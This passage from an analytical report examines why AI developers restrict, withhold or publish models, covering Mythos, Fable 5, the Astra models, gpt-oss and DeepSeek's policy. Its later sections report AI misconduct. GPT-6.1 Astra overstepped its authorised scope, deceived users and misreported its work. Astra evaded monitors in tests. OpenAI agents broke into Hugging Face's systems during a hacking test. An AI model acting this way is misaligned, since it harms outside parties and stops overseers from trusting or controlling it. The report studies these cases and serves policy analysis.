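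He supported three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. He also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

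I think Amodei's reply answers the accusation about a ban, because he publicly opposed a measure that could have brought Anthropic more customers. Anthropic still has a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, since they would also slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but it could be harder on open developers, because a regulator may reasonably demand more evidence for a model that nobody can recall. Amodei wanted test results to decide whether open models are riskier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* still found Anthropic's position ambiguous, and his support for open models does depend on which capabilities count as dangerous. If advanced programming counts, his support may not extend to the strongest open models.

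### Tests of motive

A provider's stated reasons for a restriction are weak evidence of its purpose when the restriction also helps the provider's sales. Other questions are more informative, such as whether the restriction costs the provider money, whether it applies to the provider's own products and staff, whether it would make sense if there were no competitors, and whether outsiders can check what it does.

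| Measure | Does it cost the provider money? | Does it bind the provider too? | Would it make sense without competitors? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking distillation | Very little | No, providers distil their own models | Partly, since a copy could help criminals | Hardly, because the provider holds the records |
| Hiding reasoning | Some, if customers want to read it | No, staff can read it | Partly, because it makes monitoring easier | They can't compare the summary with the original |
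| Withholding token probabilities | Little | No | Partly, because it hinders attacks on refusals | Yes |
| Refusing to sell in China | Yes | Yes, it covers Anthropic's own apps | Yes | Yes, though not who gets round it |
| Banning competing models | Little | No | No | They can read the rule but not see how the provider enforces it |
| Hidden limits on AI research | Very little | No | Partly, if AI is advancing too fast | No |
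| Visible limits on AI research | Very little | No | Partly, for the same reason | Users can see when they are blocked |
| Banning unapproved safety tests | Little | No, staff can run them | Yes, because criminals can pose as testers | Only if the provider explains its bans |
| Mandatory tests for strong models | Yes, through delays | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone publishes the results |

None of these tests is conclusive. A company may accept a cost because it expects to earn the money back through a better reputation, and a cheap measure can still prevent serious harm. A provider may also have good reason to exempt its own staff from a restriction, just as a hospital lets staff but not patients into the drug cupboard. That comparison is limited, however, because a hospital has outside inspectors and doesn't compete with its patients.

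Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocked many paying customers who were no threat to Anthropic's business, and some of them left for other models, so fear of competition is a poor explanation for it. The model's limits on AI research, by contrast, affected very few customers, most of them probably competitors or people whose work could help competitors, and left Anthropic free to do the same work. Either a company that sincerely believed it was the safest developer or one that wanted to slow its competitors might have chosen this policy.

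Anthropic could make it easier to tell whether its restrictions are meant to hold back competitors or to keep powerful tools from careless developers. It could let an independent body examine a sample of the blocked requests and decide which academics and safety-minded developers should have full access for AI research. Some competitors might qualify, which would work against the first purpose but do little harm to the second.

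## When do API providers hold back a model they could sell?

Anthropic gave up very little revenue when it limited Fable 5's help with AI research, so the decision is weak evidence of its motives. A provider gives up much more revenue when it withholds an entire model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, withdrew or shelved several of their strongest models, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government ordered or asked them to.

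| Model | Restriction began | Who had access | Stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Partners in Project Glasswing and more than 40 other organisations | It could find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic's filters weren't ready | Anthropic released Fable 5, a similar model with new filters, on 9 June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | No customers at first; from 26 June, more than 100 US companies and agencies for Mythos 5 | A US order, after a report of a way around Fable 5's filters | The government lifted its controls on 30 June |
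| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers | A US government request, and uncertainty about how much the model would help hackers | OpenAI planned a wider release in the following weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations first; a small group of testers for advanced cyber work | OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity | OpenAI planned general access within days, but limits on cyber work remain |
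| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No customers | It overstepped its authorised scope and reported its work poorly | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

Several motives could lie behind a restriction like these, and they would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Who would get access first | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured danger | People who can use the model for defence, whatever they pay | Better filters or new test results |
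| Government pressure | Customers whom officials approve | Official consent |
| Scarce computing capacity | Whoever pays most for each unit of computing | More computers, or a model that costs less to run |
| Publicity | Famous organisations | A well-timed public launch |
| Sales to selected customers | The biggest spenders, probably at a premium | Customers no longer paying extra to be first |

### Claude Mythos Preview

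Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations that make or defend widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By Anthropic's account, the model had already found thousands of "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

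Anthropic did not plan to sell this version to everybody. In a passage Willison quotes, it wrote that it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less risky Opus model. Willison was not one of the partners, but he found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable.

There is also some outside evidence that Mythos Preview is dangerous. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in. The paper also reports that, before the model's public release, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, repairs that publicity alone would not explain.

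Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Machine Herald (2026). Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams. That makes his criticism less convincing, though OpenAI could have been copying marketing that worked. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's strength, which can benefit the company even if the claim is true.

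Anthropic may have held back Mythos Preview partly because computing capacity was scarce. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 two months later, which suggests it was expensive to run. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the list price, so a lack of capacity was probably not the main reason.

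The partner list is harder to interpret because it includes some of the richest companies in the world and also the makers of software that billions of people use. Anthropic also gave access to maintainers of critical software outside this group and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which fits a concern for defence better than a search for big customers. A list of the organisations it turned away would help settle the question. Sales would be a poor explanation if Anthropic refused a large bank with no software worth defending and accepted a volunteer project with no money.

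### Why defenders might need a head start

Exploiting a software flaw takes fewer steps than fixing it. Landolt and colleagues model this as a race in rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each attempt at a step other than shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side is using.

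Suppose each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time with an old model and half the time with a new one. Excluding attacks that start from a patch, each side would need the following number of rounds on average.

| Who has the new model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 rounds | 13 rounds |
| Both | 4 rounds | 7 rounds |
| Only the defender | 8 rounds | 7 rounds |

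If both sides get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker still finishes first. The defender finishes first only with a period of exclusive access. In their fuller model, Landolt and colleagues also find that the defender gains from having a better language model than the attacker, and may gain nothing when both improve together. The developer then chooses how long to wait before selling the model to everyone, weighing the defender's gain against the delayed sales.

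The model assumes that the developer counts all of the defender's losses. A real provider that expected to bear only part of the damage would choose a shorter wait. The model also assumes that attackers always stay a generation behind, and its estimates of AI capability come from a panel of language models, so its figures deserve little weight.

A rival can also end the head start by building a similar model, so the developer doesn't fully control how long it lasts. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while using about a third of the output tokens. Anthropic's Glasswing partners therefore had under three months before another company could have sold something comparable to anyone.

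### The order against Fable 5

In less than three months, Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a Mythos-level model to the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It launched Fable 5 on 9 June and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer filters.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could control in detail what customers asked about, but it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

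Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds for the order. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the Amazon report on getting around the filters. In one case, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested its other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, could do the same.

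Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others supported it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

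On the public evidence, the danger from this technique does not justify withdrawing a model from all its users. The government may have known something it did not share, and outsiders could check if it published its test results. Anthropic added that every provider's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

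Anthropic would apparently have gone on selling Fable if the choice had been its own, so the withdrawal is not evidence of the company's caution either. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then through the cloud companies. By then Anthropic had added the stricter classifier and promised officials early access to future models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing resources for government research.

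Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off its products at will. This gave the company a good commercial reason to end its dispute with the government, whatever it thought of the order.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 20 customers

On the same day that officials approved Mythos 5's partial return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Officials approved each one individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). An executive order signed earlier in June provided for voluntary government reviews of the strongest models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished working out the process.

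OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and network defenders. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, so the threat behind even a polite request was obvious.

OpenAI also cited safety as a reason for the phased release, saying that tests could not cover every way of using Sol and so left some uncertainty. The model had not reached the company's Critical threshold, since in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers it found flaws and some of the pieces of an attack but did not put together a complete working exploit on its own.

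Fear of new abilities could explain why OpenAI restricted Sol, but it restricted two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, at the same time. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so that fear is not a convincing reason to hold back Terra. OpenAI may have found it easier to release the family together.

There is also little sign that a shortage of computers was behind the whole preview. OpenAI announced that a faster version of Sol, running on Cerebras chips, would go to selected customers in July while it added capacity. If a shortage had also been the reason for the preview, OpenAI could have said so just as openly.

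Government pressure is the best explanation for this case. OpenAI might have planned a preview anyway, though a shorter or larger one, and its correspondence with the Commerce Department could show how much the request changed its plans.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted Astra without being asked. On 1 September it announced that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found and used two unknown flaws while taking one of OpenAI's benchmarks. OpenAI was reporting these two flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. Outsiders can't check most of a company's internal results this way.

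OpenAI launched Astra two days later. It went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, then to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

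The Critical rating therefore delayed Astra and narrowed what most customers could do with it, but did not keep it off the market. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for dangerous capabilities, the company can release a Critical model once it judges that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI took the risk seriously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring every task in which Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI would be unlikely to have added this monitoring if it had restricted Astra only to save computing power.

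The same document gives reasons to wait. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded, and it controlled what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol did. OpenAI released Astra because other tests showed that it broke safety rules less often than Sol when neither was told to break them. The decision is defensible, but a company without competitors might have studied the problem for longer.

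OpenAI intended to widen cybersecurity access through Daybreak Blue, but that level still doesn't reduce refusals on Astra, so this part of the restriction remains in place after the launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, but was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* relays a report that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

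The timing is suspicious, but this would have been a clumsy way to seek publicity. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and the next day its president was due at a White House meeting on AI while Altman spoke at the company's developer conference, so it had reason to want to look responsible. But the news came out through a newspaper and left OpenAI without a new Astra to show the developers.

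Commercial interests could also explain the decision. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its results could have driven away customers. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that a somewhat better version would have earned.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had by then cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them.

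GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, according to its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted its refusals in response.

Poor reporting was one of the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new version may still have been much better at reporting than the shelved one, even if it was worse than the one already on sale. Results for all three versions on the same tests would show whether OpenAI improved the model until it met the release standard or lowered the standard as its rival prepared to list.

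### One model, several products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, with the same weights. Anthropic's software selects filters for each request when it arrives, based on the service and the customer's approval status.

| Version at launch | Cybersecurity filter | Biology and chemistry filter | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | Everyone |
| Mythos 5 | Off | On or off, depending on the approval | Glasswing partners |
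| Biology programme | On | Off | A small number of approved researchers, from a later date |

Suppose a hospital's research laboratory and a bank's security team both use the model. The laboratory could ask about biological viruses but not about breaking into servers, while the bank could get help with break-in tests. Neither would need a separately trained model, and Anthropic could withdraw either permission without changing the weights.

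Part of the difference in how strictly Astra treats accounts comes from the model itself, which OpenAI trained to be stricter with high-risk accounts. GPT-5.5-Cyber was instead a separate variant that OpenAI trained to be more permissive.

Anthropic launched both versions at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so it was not using this arrangement to charge more to customers who need the dangerous functions. If it began to charge security firms a large premium for switching a filter off, sales would become a more plausible reason for the filter.

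Scarce capacity led to a different kind of restriction. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could easily meet. It sold the model without limits to API customers, who pay for every token, but planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to buy extra credits. When subscribers pay a flat fee, heavy use takes up computing capacity without bringing in more money, so one would expect a company short of capacity to limit them rather than API customers. The Mythos restriction had excluded API customers willing to pay the full price, which suggests a motive other than scarce capacity.

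### More careful, or quicker to launch?

Control over a hosted model can make a provider either more careful or less. Suppose two models would each bring in $2 billion in their first six months. If the provider sold them without filters, misuse would cost it $3 billion for the first model and $1 billion for the second, in lawsuits, penalties and lost trust. Filters would cut those costs by five-sixths and revenue by a tenth. A provider that couldn't add filters would hold back the first model, which would lose money, and sell the second. A provider that could add them would make the most money by selling both models with filters, so it would release a model it would otherwise have held back and restrict one it would otherwise have sold unfiltered.

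| | Provider sells nothing | Sells without filters | Sells with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous model | $0 | −$1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Less dangerous model | $0 | $1 billion | about $1.6 billion |

If the provider had to sell each model without filters or not at all, it would withhold the more dangerous one and sell the other. With partial release, it sells both with filters. The public is then better protected from the less dangerous model but faces a risk from the more dangerous one that it would otherwise have avoided for now.

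The more dangerous model still causes $2 billion of damage with its filters on. If the provider bears only a quarter of the harm, $1.5 billion falls on other people. Customers may gain more than that from using the model, but the provider would launch it even if they didn't.

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 fit the first row fairly well. Anthropic waited until it had strong filters before selling the model widely. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem. Making the biology filter deliberately broad also let it launch sooner.

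Providers can correct mistakes after launch, which also makes launching early more attractive. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 within hours of the order and added a new filter before restoring access.

But later correction can't undo some kinds of harm. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a serious flaw during its first three days on sale would still have known about it after the shutdown. A provider also has to notice misuse before it can correct it. Testers reported the technique that led to the June order, but a criminal with a better one would have kept it secret. Outside tests before release are therefore worth more for rare, severe dangers than for spam, where a provider can watch what happens and adjust.

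### Written commitments and competitors

Developers have promised in writing to restrict dangerous models. Landolt and colleagues note that the main frameworks set capability levels at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model. The frameworks don't determine who should get access first or how long others should wait. Anthropic could therefore choose Glasswing's members at its own discretion, and OpenAI could choose its testers the same way.

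A developer can also change its commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this condition is that if Anthropic stops while OpenAI continues, Anthropic loses customers and the public may face much the same danger from OpenAI's model. But two companies can't both have a significant lead over each other, so if each adopted the condition, neither would have to pause in a close race, when both have the most reason to hurry. The condition matters most to a company that is far ahead, which would lose less by pausing anyway.

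Two months after weakening the promise, Anthropic nevertheless held back Mythos Preview. It went further in November, while OpenAI remained close behind. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. He described this delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, and said the company had suffered "costly delays".

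The pause came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, so investors were already nervous. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have chosen another moment. But Anthropic still sells Fable 5.2 during the pause, so it loses only the extra revenue a better model would have earned.

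Amodei used the same essay to call for mandatory testing and other rules that would also bind competitors, so the pause may have been partly an argument for regulation. The length of the pause will be better evidence of Anthropic's motives. If OpenAI releases a clearly stronger model and Anthropic still waits for its own safety work, Anthropic can't be acting mainly out of fear of losing customers.

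By then, competition had not stopped either company from holding back a model, but most of the restrictions they chose freely were short, partial, or limited to the successor of a model already on sale. A written promise matters most when delaying a release is expensive, and Anthropic weakened its promise for that situation.

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of hacking skill, and they went beyond their assigned tasks. Identity checks, usage policies and limits on customers' accounts could not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

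OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. If so, customers were using the company's models under stricter controls than its own researchers were. In a later simulation of the test that had gone wrong, OpenAI gave the models hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did.

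After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. It also isolated its training systems better and monitored them more closely. These precautions affect a model long before the company decides whether to sell it.

Internal controls will matter more if developers don't release their strongest models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November, based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, but harder to control, and that some might never be released to the public. Neither company had announced a policy of withholding models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not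 remove the risk.

A developer that withholds a model loses less than the value of the missed sales, because its own staff can still use the model. If a model speeds up AI research, it might be worth more to the developer when used only internally than when sold, since competitors could buy access too. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, which gives its staff time to look for problems. Customers might wait months for the same model or never get it.

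## What do developers who publish weights have reason to do instead?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't fix or withdraw the model after discovering a problem, as a company selling access can, so it has to find the model's dangers before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generation model. After it came out, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The original download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate.

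Suppose a model has a hidden ability that causes $1 million of harm a week. An API provider notices after four weeks and blocks it, limiting the harm to $4 million. An open developer may notice just as quickly, but if people go on using their copies for two years, the harm reaches about $104 million. A test before release with an even chance of finding the problem would prevent $2 million of harm on average for the API provider's model and $52 million for the open developer's.

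Early testing therefore benefits the public far more when a developer publishes the weights, but it may not benefit the developer more. The developer keeps no logs of what people do with their copies, and victims will struggle to trace the harm back to it, so it probably bears a smaller share of the harm than an API provider does. An open developer that tests thoroughly may do so for its reputation, to satisfy a regulator, or because its staff care.

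### Leaving material out of the training data

An API provider can more easily put off filtering its training data. OpenAI had treated GPT-3 as a research project and filtered its data only lightly. When this caused problems for customers, it could add filters around the model and prepare cleaner data for the next one. OpenAI warned, though, that it is hard to define what to remove from training data, and that filtering can introduce harmful biases.

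A developer who publishes weights can't add filters to other people's copies, and anyone can train the model to stop refusing. But if the model never learned how to make a dangerous virus more infectious, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. An attacker has to find the right texts and pay for more training to teach it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full data and others on data without most of the text that could help someone make a biological weapon.

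The team flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards that developers add after the main training. But the attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. An attacker with more money could use more, if they could find enough relevant text.

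Filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. An attacker with the right scientific papers, or a search tool that finds them, could ask a filtered model to explain them. Adding a second defence that interferes with the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects helped, but no defence tested withstood an attack that combined further training with documents in the prompt.

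These models were also far too small to help much with a real weapon. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model like Kimi K3. Filtering is also better suited to biological weapons than to hacking. A developer can remove papers on a few viruses and still train a model that programs well, but a model that can find and fix software flaws has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

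Filtering training data removes knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. Anthropic can sell Mythos 5 to an approved biology laboratory with one classifier switched off, because the knowledge is still in the weights. An API provider therefore gives up more by filtering the data than a developer who publishes weights does. The provider may still have reason to filter if it fears that somebody will steal the weights or get around its classifiers.

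### Attacking the model before anyone else can

OpenAI faced the same problem as other developers who publish weights when it released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and alter them. It had filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of their training data. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were out.

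*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the most important tests. The team retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a well-equipped attacker would. For biology, they removed its refusals and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to run programs and solve hacking exercises.

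The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions and counting refusals, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. But attackers can keep the weights for years and will have better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in 2025. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having rated that model correctly.

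The release probably cost OpenAI few sales. OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days later, so customers who wanted the company's best model still had to buy access.

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, took a similar approach to two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's tests for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, for ordinary misuse, and for how the models respond to harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The company paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. It also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become.

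Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules, Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable people, and FAR.AI tried to get its help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise when it was being tested.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It recognised that a model can add risk even if it isn't the most capable, for instance if it is easier to customise or accepts images and sound. In its view, a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The company might first offer a stronger model through monitored API access or hosted fine-tuning, then publish the weights later if defences improved.

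A developer can therefore use an API as a trial before publishing a model's weights, much as OpenAI used the smaller versions of GPT-2. The trial shows how people misuse a model with safeguards, but not what they would do after retraining it, which the developer still has to find out for itself.

### When DeepSeek would keep its weights

DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models since it became famous in January 2025. In December 2025, Transformer criticised DeepSeek for skipping safety tests on its v3.2 model, but said the model was probably too weak to be dangerous. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which sets conditions for withholding weights.

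*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) summarises DeepSeek's 12-page policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then sorts the model into one of three levels in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

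| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's risk limits, strict safeguards, approval by its ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the limit |

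*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses weights separately from its website and API because the safeguards on its servers aren't included with the weights. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without those safeguards. At L2 it prefers protections that still work after release, which gives it a reason to filter training data.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could presumably also offer an L3 model through its API without releasing the weights, provided the hosted version passed its own assessment. DeepSeek would then be operating more like OpenAI and Anthropic, just as its models became more valuable. Outsiders would have the same trouble telling whether it was withholding weights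 for safety or for commercial reasons.

The policy resembles the recommendation in *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, that developers base openness on demonstrated safety instead of ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. But DeepSeek itself decides whether a model meets the conditions. Its committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee invites outside experts only when it sees a need, and the record of the safety margin is internal.

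DeepSeek is subject to some outside checks. It promises to publish a model card with every release, including a summary of the test results and the reasons for releasing. It had also commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess its V4-Pro model, and the results came out a week before the policy. 刘 notes that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will face that conflict when it has an L3 model and a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

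### Why give the weights away?

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's, because selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. He also wrote that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's model, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps, and hoped outside developers would build tools that made Llama cheaper and better.

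A company can act on these reasons purely out of self-interest. If Meta's competitors sell models and Meta doesn't, a good free model costs the competitors more revenue than it costs Meta. Meta did earn a little from access, though. A court filing made public in March 2025 showed that Meta took a share of the revenue some companies earned by hosting Llama.

Meta changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which it offered through its own apps and an API without publishing the weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a developer can adjust its openness as its prospects change. Safety may also have been a reason, since Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as its models grew more powerful.

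Both explanations predict that Meta would keep its strongest model closed, so the decision alone doesn't favor either one. Tests like those on gpt-oss would help, because the safety explanation would be weaker if a version of Spark modified to cause harm added little to what existing open models can do. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for the US to lower barriers to open models, as the Hindustan Times reported. Meta now has both open and closed models, as OpenAI does.

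Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on its cloud. Developers had published more than 150,000 altered versions of Qwen by August 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that Xu and colleagues cite. Many of these developers pay Alibaba nothing, but some customers will prefer to rent computers and buy support from the company that made the model. Thinking Machines Lab is in a similar position because it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models.

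A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to it can filter and monitor the copies it hosts. But a customer who dislikes the filters can take the same model to another host, so the company may lose especially many sales if its filters are strict.

Other Chinese developers have tried various ways to make money from open weights, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) considers it uncertain whether these will last. It also finds that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial part and isn't guaranteed to continue. Publishing weights can therefore make sense for a company even before its customers pay enough to cover the cost of training.

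### How price and openness work together

Xu and colleagues modeled this choice over two periods. A developer, the incumbent, sells a language model to a company that adapts it for its own users, such as the tutoring company from earlier in the report. In the second period a rival arrives, and the tutoring company chooses between the two developers.

The incumbent first sets its fee and its openness, meaning how much information, software and legal freedom it gives customers to adapt its model. Published weights are only one part of openness. More openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt in the first period, but some of what it publishes, such as tools for preparing data or testing a product, will also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt later.

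The tutoring company then decides how much to invest in adapting the model. As pupils use the chatbot, the company's staff learn which prompts work and where the model tends to fail. That makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt again, but doesn't help with the rival's. In the second period, the company stays with the incumbent if that is the better deal.

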